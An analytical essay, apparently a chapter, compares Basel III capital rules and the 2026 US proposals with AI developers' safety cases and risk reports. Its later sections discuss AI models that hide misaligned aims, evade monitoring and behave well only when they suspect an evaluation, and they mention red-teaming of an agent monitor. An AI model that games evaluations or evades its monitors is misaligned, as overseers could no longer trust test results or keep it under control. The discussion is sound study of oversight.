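The output floor that the Basel Committee agreed in December 2017 took effect only where a country wrote it into its own rules. After the one-year delay for the pandemic, the Committee's timetable put the floor at 65% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2028. Australia applied the full 72.5% from January 2023. The larger banking centres went more slowly and chose different paths. The last column shows how much each floor adds in 2026 to the risk-weighted assets of a bank whose models give 55% of the standardised total:

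| | Floor applies from | Level for late 2026 | Date for 72.5% | Increase for a bank at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2023 | 67.5% | None since February 2025 | 23% |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | 65% | January 2028 | 18% |
| Japan (large international banks) | March 2024 | 60% | March 2029 | 9% |
| European Union | January 2025 | 55% | January 2030 | None |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Not yet in force | January 2030 | None |
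| United States | No output floor | None | None proposed | Not applicable |

Canada suspended its timetable for raising the floor but still has the highest floor of the six. Its supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, first set the floor at 65% and raised it to 67.5% in 2024. It then delayed the next increase by a year, and in February 2025 postponed all further increases indefinitely, promising banks at least two years' notice before resuming them.

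The EU's floor is effectively lower than its headline level, because transitional reliefs also shrink the standardised total to which the percentage applies. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts the company's PD at 0.5% or less. With the floor at 72.5%, a €100 million loan to such a company adds €3.8 million to the capital requirement of a bank bound by the floor, instead of €5.8 million. The Nordic banking associations had asked for a very similar relief in 2018. Member states may also allow a risk weight of 10%, half the normal figure, on the safest part of home mortgages with a record of low losses. Until the end of 2029, the floor can't raise a bank's risk-weighted assets by more than 25%.

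The relief for companies depends on the same estimates of probability of default (PD) that the floor is supposed to check. A bank that reports a PD of 0.4% for a borrower whose true PD is 0.8% lowers both its modelled capital requirement and its floor.

The UK planned to start in 2025, moved the date to 2026, and in January 2025 moved it again to January 2027. The floor is due to start at 60% and reach 72.5% in 2030, so the delays shortened the transition without changing its end date. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority said the last delay would give it time to see what the United States would do. The EU gave a similar reason when it twice postponed its new rules for trading risk, the second time to January 2027.

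### The American proposal of 2023

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC published their first plan for adopting the final Basel III rules in July 2023. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work. The plan would have ended banks' own models for credit risk and operational risk and kept them for trading risk, subject to the 72.5% floor. Large banks would still have calculated their capital ratios under two sets of rules and used the lower result.

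The agencies estimated that it would also have raised common equity requirements by 16% for the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). For the biggest banks alone, the increase would have been 19%, Banking Dive reports.

Two of the six Federal Reserve governors voted against the plan, and the banks campaigned against it with television advertising. Critics objected partly to its design, which set risk weights for home mortgages 20 percentage points above those in the Basel text and included an operational risk charge that fell heavily on banks earning fees from credit cards or wealth management. Christopher Waller, one of the dissenting governors, objected that the Federal Reserve's annual stress test already required capital for trading and operational losses, so the new charges would count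 the same risks twice.

These criticisms of particular charges were fair, but they weren't a defence of banks' credit models. The Collins Amendment had already stopped large American banks from using those models to lower their capital requirements, so the banks lost little when the agencies proposed to abolish the models.

In a September 2024 speech, Barr outlined a milder version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%. The agencies never issued it, although EconoTimes calls it a re-proposal. Barr stepped down as vice chair in February 2025 but stayed on the board as a governor. Michelle Bowman, who had cast the other vote against the 2023 plan, succeeded him as vice chair that June.

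### The package of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals. The first applies the final Basel III rules to the largest banks. The second lowers risk weights for most other banks. The third changes the surcharge on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to release the proposals for public comment, with Barr against, and the FDIC's board voted unanimously to do so, according to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026).

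The staff's estimates of the effect on common equity requirements appear in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026):

| | Proposals alone | With the planned stress-test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest banks | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Other large banks | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller banks | −7.8% | Not given |

Press reports often said the proposals would cut capital requirements by 4.8%, but half of that cut comes from changes to the stress test. The surcharge changes have a larger effect than the Basel proposal. Barr estimates that they would lower requirements by 3.8%, or $33 billion. If that figure covers the same banks, the Basel proposal alone would raise their requirements by about 1.4%, and Bowman had also predicted a small increase from it.

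For the largest banks, the Basel proposal would make these changes:

| | Rules in force in 2026 | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of calculations | Two, and the lower ratio counts | One |
| Credit risk | Regulator's weights, with banks' models as a second calculation | Regulator's weights only |
| Operational risk | Banks' models, in the second calculation only | Regulator's formula |
| Trading risk | Banks' models, with supervisors' approval | New standardised method, or banks' models with approval |
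| Output floor | None, but the Collins Amendment stops models from lowering the total | None |

The credit rules still rely partly on the bank's own judgement. American law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings, so the bank decides whether a corporate borrower counts as investment grade. The risk weight is 65% for investment-grade borrowers and 100% for others. The 2023 plan allowed the lower weight only for companies with publicly traded securities, and the new proposal drops that condition. On a $100 million loan, classifying the borrower as investment grade cuts the capital requirement from $8 million to $5.2 million. That is a larger proportional cut than a bank got under the IRB formula by halving a PD from 1% to 0.5%. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks understated their PDs most for companies without traded securities, which are the companies this change covers.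 However, examiners can check a yes-or-no classification more easily than a PD, and the bank can't use it to get a weight below 65%.

The rules were still not final on 6 December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote that month, Reuters reported (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The board then announced a vote for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). A final vote would not by itself put the rules into effect. The March text named no starting date, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work.

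### Why the missing floor matters less without credit models

If credit risk and operational risk are standardised in both of the totals that the output floor compares, only the trading part can differ. Suppose two banks each have a standardised total of 100, and their models cut the trading part by three-quarters:

| | Mainly a lender | Mainly a trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, operational and other risks | 90 | 60 |
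| Trading risk, standardised | 10 | 40 |
| Trading risk, own models | 2.5 | 10 |
| Total using models | 92.5 | 70 |
| Output floor | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Increase caused by the floor | None | 3.6% |

The 72.5% floor can bind only a bank whose trading risk makes up more than 27.5% of its standardised total, so it could never bind the lender, even if the lender's models put its trading risk at zero. In Europe, where banks may still model mortgages and company loans, the same floor can add a third to a bank's risk-weighted assets.

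For most American banks, abolishing credit models restricts the use of models more than the floor would have. But internal models did the most harm before 2008 in the trading book, and the proposal restricts them less there than the Basel text does. *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026) says the proposal recognises more diversification between positions and allows wider use of models where the data are good enough. Diversification was one of the points on which banks disagreed widely in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise.

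Barr objected in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that the proposal "rejects that output floor entirely" and uses the standardised result as a cap on the capital a bank needs for trading risk. If the standardised method gives $5 billion, a bank whose model gives $3 billion would need $3 billion, and one whose model gives $7 billion would need only $5 billion. The Collins Amendment works the opposite way, so a bank's model can raise its requirement but not lower it.

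One reasonable argument for a cap is that, without it, a bank that builds a better model and finds more risk has to hold more capital than a rival that never looked. But a cap means the requirement ignores the model whenever it indicates that the regulator's formula is too low. A bank could also submit a model without any risk of raising its requirement.

Barr also picked out two changes that concern positions like those that caused UBS's losses in 2007. The proposal reduces the extra charge for risks that have too little price data to model. It also gives all securitisations a lower charge that the Basel text reserves for simple and transparent ones.

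### Duplication

Bowman's first argument for the package is that the two sets of calculations create a burden without a corresponding benefit. The old arrangement is hard to defend. American banks maintained expensive credit models that could only increase their capital requirements, so they had a strong incentive to keep the models from doing so.

Barr wanted the largest banks to go on calculating their requirements under the relatively simple standardised approach as well as the new one. He did not ask to keep the credit models. He argued that doing both calculations would cost the banks little, and that using two methods that assess risk differently can make mistakes in either easier to find. Requiring both would also keep the rules in line with the Collins Amendment.

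The second calculation would be more useful the more its method differed from the first. For credit risk, both would use weights set by the regulator, so they would probably share many errors. For trading risk, a second method that leaves out the bank's models would be a check on those models and would partly replace the missing output floor.

### Calibration to actual risk

Bowman also argues that requirements should match the risk of each activity. She said the agencies had reviewed every element on its merits and had not started from a target for the total. Federal Reserve staff repeated this at the March meeting and added that they had compared the result with the 2019 requirements and found that it mostly offset the increases since then. Someone therefore judged the total as well as the parts, even if the agencies had not started from a target.

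Bowman and Barr disagree most clearly about short-term wholesale funding, the money a bank borrows for short periods from other institutions and markets. Northern Rock and Bear Stearns both ran out of it. When the Federal Reserve designed the G-SIB surcharge in 2015, it intended this funding to account for 20% of a bank's score, but it turned out to account for about 30%. Bowman wants to restore the 20%. Barr argues that if banks rely on such funding more than the Federal Reserve expected, the problem is bigger than expected, which is no reason to give it less weight.

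Barr points out that short-term wholesale funding rose from about 30% to 40% of the largest banks' risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. The staff replied that it had stayed at around 20% of their total assets. Both figures can be right because banks have held more low-risk assets since the pandemic, and these add much more to total assets than to risk-weighted assets. A bank with more cash and government bonds can also survive a run for longer, which favours the staff's measure. But Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, asked whether the funding would now leave faster in a crisis, and the staff said their analysis of the proposal had not covered that.

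Barr and the staff also disagree about trading risk. According to Barr, the changes to the market risk rules and the stress test together lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%, although the final Basel rules were meant to strengthen this part of the framework. The staff estimated a reduction of about 6% for market risk defined narrowly, but said the requirement for trading activities as a whole rises moderately once the new charges for derivatives and for the operational risk of trading are included. The wider measure better reflects the package's overall effect, since a bank has to meet all the charges at once. It is less reassuring about market risk itself, because a charge for operational risk does not grow when a bank takes a more dangerous position.

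### The cost to lending

Bowman thinks that capital requirements that are too high make banks lend less and push business to firms outside the banking rules. Her main example is home loans. Over about 15 years, much of mortgage lending and payment collection has moved to non-banks. The package would lower the weights on many loans and stop requiring banks to deduct part of their mortgage-servicing rights (the rights to collect payments for a fee) from capital. The staff expect total lending to rise, even though the new weights favour safer borrowers.

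Barr supports several of these measures individually and says the Basel reforms could be adopted without materially weakening the capital rules. He objects that the proposal for other banks mostly adopts the parts of the large-bank rules that lower risk weights and leaves out the parts that raise them. He also disputes that it mainly helps small local banks, since banks with more than $100 billion of assets would benefit too.

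The staff estimate the combined effect of all the changes, including the looser leverage rule, at $117 billion of Tier 1 capital across the banking system, a little under 6% of the more than $2 trillion that banks have. The staff expect the risk of bank failures to rise by an "immaterial amount", and say that requirements will remain at least as strict as before the pandemic and within the range that academic studies consider best. That range is wide, and the equity ratios of 20 to 30% that Admati and Hellwig proposed are far above anything either governor has suggested.

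Barr calls the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" and says they would make banks and the financial system less resilient. *Courting Crisis* (Kress 2026), a commentary written jointly with the editors of the website Money and Banking, also concludes that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks. Barr also noted that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. The ECB's review of banks' models took about five years, and with fewer examiners the Federal Reserve will find it harder to review trading models as their use widens.

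### The leverage rule

The leverage requirement changed before the March proposals. The largest American banks must meet an enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, a stricter version of Basel III's leverage ratio. It used to require Tier 1 capital of 5% of total exposures at the holding company and 6% at its insured banks. Under the final rule of November 2025, both requirements are 3% plus half of the surcharge that the G-SIB would have under the international method. For the insured banks, the addition is limited to one percentage point, so their requirement fell to at most 4%.

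The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, and banks could adopt it from 1 January, according to *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*. Bowman had argued that the old level was based on forecasts of reserves and other safe assets that were very different from what banks hold. When the leverage ratio is a bank's tightest constraint, it discourages the bank from holding such assets. Regulators had originally adopted risk weights because of this problem.

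Barr voted against the rule. In his dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025), he argued that it would reduce the largest banks' ability to absorb losses without a clear benefit, and would help them expand at the expense of smaller banks.

Barr's later point about the order of the changes is stronger. A bank needs enough capital to meet the higher of its risk-based and leverage requirements. Suppose these are $100 billion and $98 billion. If regulators cut the risk-based requirement to $94 billion, the bank still needs $98 billion. But if they have already cut the leverage requirement to $90 billion, it needs only $94 billion. Supporters of the looser leverage rule had said it would have little effect because the risk-based rules were strong. Four months later, the agencies proposed to relax those too. Barr calculates that the looser leverage rule makes the March package's reduction 0.6 percentage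 points larger for the biggest holding companies and 2.3 points larger for the biggest insured banks. For the G-SIBs, he puts the total reduction at 6.0% of required Tier 1 capital, or $60 billion.

### The stress test

Since the 2007–2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve has tested large banks every year against a hypothetical severe recession. It calculates the losses with its own models and uses the result to set an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. American supervisors therefore have a second estimate of each bank's losses, from an institution with no interest in a low number, which they lacked under the 1996 amendment and Basel II.

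Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, demanding more openness about its stress test. In February 2026 it froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could revise its models after public comment (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 30 September it adopted the main changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public may now comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's buffer will be based on the average of its two latest test results.

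With averaging, a bank whose stress test implies a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next will need 4% in the second year instead of 5%. The Federal Reserve expects averaging and the other changes to halve the yearly swings without materially changing overall requirements, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging doesn't change the long-run level, but a bank whose risk has just gone up has a year before its requirement reflects the whole increase. This is a milder form of the weakness in a VaR based on last year's prices. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) says in its subtitle that averaging reduces volatility but "not fragility".

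In one stricter change, banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the set that produces the larger loss will count.

The Federal Reserve's openness about its models is harder to judge. Outside experts need to see the models to find errors in them, and a public agency should be able to explain a requirement worth billions of dollars. But a bank that knows the models in detail can choose positions on which they predict small losses, much as banks chose assets to suit the fixed weights of Basel I. Barr, who again cast the only vote against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wanted the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

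All the large banks passed in 2026, and they then paid out a record amount in dividends and share buybacks. This weakens the argument that capital requirements are holding back lending, since a bank short of capital for good loans would not normally pay so much to shareholders. The argument could still hold, because a requirement can make particular loans unprofitable even for a bank with capital to spare. Investors seem to expect more payouts, and Gayed's newsletter recommends JPMorgan's shares partly for that reason.

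### Three measures of tightness

Bowman calls the end of credit models the package's largest departure from the Basel agreement, and says in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (Bowman, 2026) that it makes American requirements higher than those of foreign competitors. Barr counts more than 20 material departures that lower requirements. Both can be right, because they are describing different departures. According to the staff, the Basel proposal as a whole would still require more capital than the Basel text.

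Two accounts of how tight a country's capital rules are can disagree and both be right, because "tight" may refer to the amount of capital, to how far banks can use their own models, or to how closely the country follows the common standard. A country can be strict on one and lenient on another. Suppose a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at $600 billion and it must hold 12% of that, or $72 billion. If the regulator stops the bank from using its models, the bank loses its influence over the calculation, and the same assets might come to $800 billion. But if the requirement is then 8.5%, the bank needs only $68 billion, which is less than before.

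The American package is close to this case for lending. It removes nearly all of the banks' influence over credit risk weights, gives them more influence over trading risk, and lowers total capital requirements. The EU has kept credit models and is slowly limiting how much capital banks can save by using them. A study of whether banks understate their risks can help regulators decide how much freedom to give them, but it can't determine the right total amount of capital, which depends on how much society would pay to avoid a crisis.

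Without agreement between countries, banks in lenient countries can undercut the rest, as they did before Basel I, and banks' published capital ratios are hard to compare across countries. Bowman thinks American regulators should judge a rule by whether it suits American banks and measures their risk, rather than by whether it matches the Basel text, and she notes that the Basel Committee lets countries adapt its standards. Barr fears that a much weaker American version would start a "race to the bottom", and that other countries will follow the United States in rejecting the floor. The delays of 2024 and 2025 partly support his view, since Canada, the UK and the EU all waited to see what other countries, especially the United States, would do. But they postponed the next step in the floor or the rules for trading risk, and none of them used the delay to repeal the floor.

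## How far safety arguments written by AI developers resemble banks' models

Like banks, the companies that build the most capable AI models assess the risks of their own products. They have no capital requirement to calculate, so their assessments are mostly written arguments that a model is safe enough to use or release. Engineers call such an argument a safety case.

### What a safety case is

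*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The arguments break this objective into smaller claims, and the evidence, such as test results, supports each claim. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and with which safeguards.

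The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. When a developer uses a safety case only for its own decisions, the writer, reviewer and decision-maker may all work for the same company.

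Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had followed detailed design rules, but critics argued that the rules did not encourage them to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues think AI is a good candidate for safety cases because fixed rules would be hard to write and would soon be out of date. The technology changes quickly, nobody fully understands it, and developers know more about it than regulators do.

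William McDonough of the New York Fed gave much the same reasons in 1998 for letting banks use their own models. Safety cases also share drawbacks with those models. Buhl and colleagues warn that a subjective review may pass an inadequate safety case, and that regulators may come to depend on the industry for their knowledge. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

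### What developers publish

A developer's safety framework is a general policy that names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets thresholds above which the company promises extra safeguards. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, lists on its *Updates* page at least eight companies that had published a framework by February 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Developers also publish system cards, which accompany new models and report their test results.

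The closest thing to a safety case is the risk report, a long argument about how much danger a company's models pose. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, published risk reports in February and August 2026. The August report also covers a model that the company used internally and did not plan to release.

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes its case in eight claims. It argues, among other things, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and that if it had not, it would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

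If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. But a model that can hide its aims from Anthropic's tests may also be good at evading its monitoring. If the chance of stopping such a model is only 20%, the risk doubles to 1.6%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. In the IRB formula, the regulator sets the corresponding number, the correlation between borrowers, but an AI developer has to judge for itself how closely the two failures are linked.

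These claims also need more judgement than older ones did. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model was not capable enough to do serious harm, which a developer can test fairly directly. They thought later ones would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and they thought no well-established methods existed for showing either. Much of Anthropic's August argument is already of this harder kind.

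### The two systems compared

The table compares the IRB approach with the largely voluntary system under which developers publish their safety arguments:

| | Bank's credit estimates | Developer's safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method | The regulator writes the formula, and the bank chooses how to estimate its inputs | The developer chooses the argument, the tests and usually the threshold |
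| Who holds the data | The bank, but supervisors can demand loan records | The developer, and outsiders see what it agrees to share |
| What a low estimate permits | Less capital for the same loans | Using or releasing a model without further safeguards |
| Who gains from it | The bank's shareholders and managers | The developer, which saves time and money |
| Who can check it | A supervisor with the power to reject the model | Mostly reviewers whom the developer invites |

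Developers have more freedom than banks to choose their methods. No bank can change the once-in-a-thousand-years standard in the IRB formula. Anthropic updated its threshold for the automation of AI research between its two 2026 risk reports, then assessed itself against the new version. The change may have been an improvement, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's permission to make it.

Under the IRB formula, almost every cut in a PD saves a bank some capital, whereas an AI developer gains most if a lower risk estimate keeps its model below a threshold. One would therefore expect developers to understate risk mainly when the honest estimate is close to the threshold. Begley and colleagues found something similar in trading books, where banks with four exceptions took much more care to avoid another than banks with five.

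A developer can also have a reason to report a high number. Investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research, a subject Anthropic discussed in its share offering documents. A bank gets no comparable benefit from reporting that its borrowers are likely to default.

Outside checks on AI developers depend heavily on the developer's consent, whereas a bank supervisor does not need a bank's permission to publish criticism of it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

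Outside reviewers sometimes test a developer's systems as well as read its safety arguments. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Such testing is closer to a bank supervisor's on-site inspection, although OpenAI could have refused it.

Several writers have compared AI with finance. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (2023) says that executives in both industries use opaque mathematical models that they barely understand, and that boards and regulators are even further removed from those models. It concludes that self-regulation is necessary but insufficient. Touzet and colleagues compare risk management in AI with that in five other industries, including finance.

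*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes an early-warning system covering AI that developers use internally, makes the most direct comparison. It calls AI governance "structurally analogous" to bank regulation before 2008, because finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and checking models one at a time does not address risks that build up across the industry. The SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns is a good example of the first point, since the staff saw the firm's problems but did not make it reduce them.

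### What Anthropic reported about its own acceleration

The best-documented example of a developer's estimate near a threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. If each model does much of the work of building the next one, capabilities may grow too fast for safety work and outside oversight to keep up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

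Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR had access to a private version that was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private version's figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

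The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it was an understatement because it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It disagreed about the warning sign, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

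METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was moving by October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted no payment from Anthropic. The main benchmark evidence came from an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The estimates from August to October look like this:

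| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| Benchmark index, METR's main analysis, October | 1.9 (likely range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

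The October figures can't show that the August report was wrong, because they include later models and their uncertainty range extends well above and below two. The private wording is better evidence because it shows what Anthropic thought when it published the report. A bank does something similar if it can defend a probability of default of either 0.5% or 1% and reports only the lower figure, though Anthropic's central estimate was on the side of the threshold that it reported.

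None of this shows a motive. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about the difference. The same public report also contained information unfavourable to the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month failure to run filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, though generally critical, welcomes how much the company disclosed voluntarily.

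Anthropic says the speed-up is real but hard to measure. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In its share-offering papers in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

One case can't establish a general tendency. Behn and colleagues had thousands of loans and could compare the same borrower at different banks. The AI case involves one developer and one number, and it is public partly because Anthropic allowed unusually close scrutiny. Developers that allow less scrutiny may have understated by more or by less, and outsiders would not know.

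### Missing records, units and formulas

A bank with 100,000 mortgages and a PD of 0.5% should see about 500 defaults a year, so it will soon notice if the true rate is twice as high. Developers have no comparable record of catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective of less than one chance in ten million per year. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support that objective from experience alone with 95% confidence, or 30,000 years with a thousand systems running side by side.

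Self-assessment is riskier for AI developers than for banks because errors can go undetected for longer. Economists eventually found that more companies defaulted than German banks' estimated probabilities of default implied. An AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk could be ten times too low and still look right for decades.

Developers have plenty of data on what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it. A model's score on a hacking test is one input to an estimate of expected harm, which also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how well the target defends itself.

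Even the speed of research has no agreed unit. Cotra explains how one acceleration can produce several quite different numbers. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. If progress doubles while computing power grows as before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. New methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the work, because the effect of extra work is only its square root:

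speed-up in researchers' work = (speed-up in methods)²

Speeding up methods two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. So a company could honestly describe the same situation as "twice as fast" or "twelve times as fast", depending on whether it means the models' progress or the researchers' work.

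The Basel Committee gave 17 banks the same portfolio and compared their answers in euros. The highest was up to three times the lowest, but the disagreement was at least visible. AI developers' conclusions that a risk is "low" or "very low" cannot be compared this way, which also helps a company that wants to give a reassuring answer.

A common numerical measure of AI risk would also have dangers. INSEAD Knowledge warns against copying finance's "riskometers", since measures built from past crises may overlook the most important risks of a technology that has had none. UBS had this problem when its VaR model put the risk of $50 billion of mortgage securities at almost zero. A developer that admits it can't calculate a probability at least avoids relying on a misleadingly precise figure.

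The lack of a formula has mixed effects. Developers have no precise target, whereas a bank can calculate exactly how much capital it saves by lowering an estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5%. But a bank whose model is not approved must still meet the standardised requirement. A developer with a weak safety case often faces no standard requirement, so the decision rests on judgement, usually the developer's own.

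AI developers' safety arguments are probably closest to the operational risk models some banks built under Basel II, which estimated rare and varied losses without a formula from the regulator. The Basel Committee abandoned those models in 2017, so by this comparison the safety arguments resemble the part of banks' modelling that worked least well.

### Models that recognise a test

A loan does not behave differently because someone is estimating its probability of default, although banks changed their lending to suit the rules and traders chose positions whose risks the models missed.

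Buhl and colleagues warn that AI models may deliberately change their behaviour to pass evaluations. But a model that suspects it is being tested can still behave as it would elsewhere.

If suspicion does change a model's behaviour, good results become much weaker evidence. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of ordinary situations. A developer tries it in 100 realistic scenarios, and it suspects a test in 96 of them:

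| | Suspicion makes no difference | It behaves well whenever it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which it could misbehave | 100 | 4 |
| Expected cases of misbehaviour | 5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a perfect result | 0.6% | 81% |

In the right-hand column, the developer would most likely see a perfect result from a model that misbehaves in one in twenty ordinary situations. The example assumes the worst case for how suspicion affects the model, but the developer can't rule that case out by repeating the same kind of test. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its August argument, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

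This is the clearest way self-assessment is riskier for AI than for banks. The problem can arise even if nobody at the company wants a low estimate, and an outside tester using the same methods would be misled in the same way. Buhl and colleagues think developers may have to rely more on understanding how a model works internally, but in 2024 even the developers lacked that understanding.

### No cushion when the estimate is wrong

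Capital absorbs losses from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw. A bank that understates its risks holds too little capital, but what it holds still gives some protection. A safety case is meant to prevent harm, and it provides nothing to absorb the damage if its main argument fails.

A safety case has to cover every important way in which things could go wrong, because a developer can reason carefully about every danger on its list and still be wrong if the list is incomplete. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that the company's threat modelling, the work of identifying these dangers, is sufficient. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases are no substitute for a systematic search for such dangers, because they are not meant to provide one.

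The difference makes errors more serious for AI, but how much more depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its argument. If a model offered over the internet turns out to help criminals, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. But the developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded, or undo a large loss of life.

The losses also fall on different people. A bank's shareholders lose money first, which gives them some reason to want accurate estimates, although deposit insurance and government rescues weaken that incentive. In an AI catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who never invested in the developer, and the developer's own loss could be a tiny part of the total. The argument that supervisors could rely on banks' wish to survive is therefore weaker for AI developers.

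### An argument that others can challenge

Developers' safety arguments improve on banks' published figures in one respect, by making at least part of the reasoning public. An outsider who sees a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% can dispute only the number, because banks document their models mainly for their supervisors. Readers of a developer's risk report can check whether the evidence supports each claim.

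The February 2026 report shows how useful outside review can be. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had not considered that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the work, which was the subject of the dispute in the autumn.

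METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report's evidence alone. A reviewer who saw only the rating "very low" could not have known that the conclusion was sound but the argument for it was poor, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve the argument. Being able to read the argument makes self-assessment safer here than it would be if reviewers saw only a single number.

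The benefit depends on how much of the evidence is public. METR's investigators could publish their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially if AI may already be advancing too fast. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

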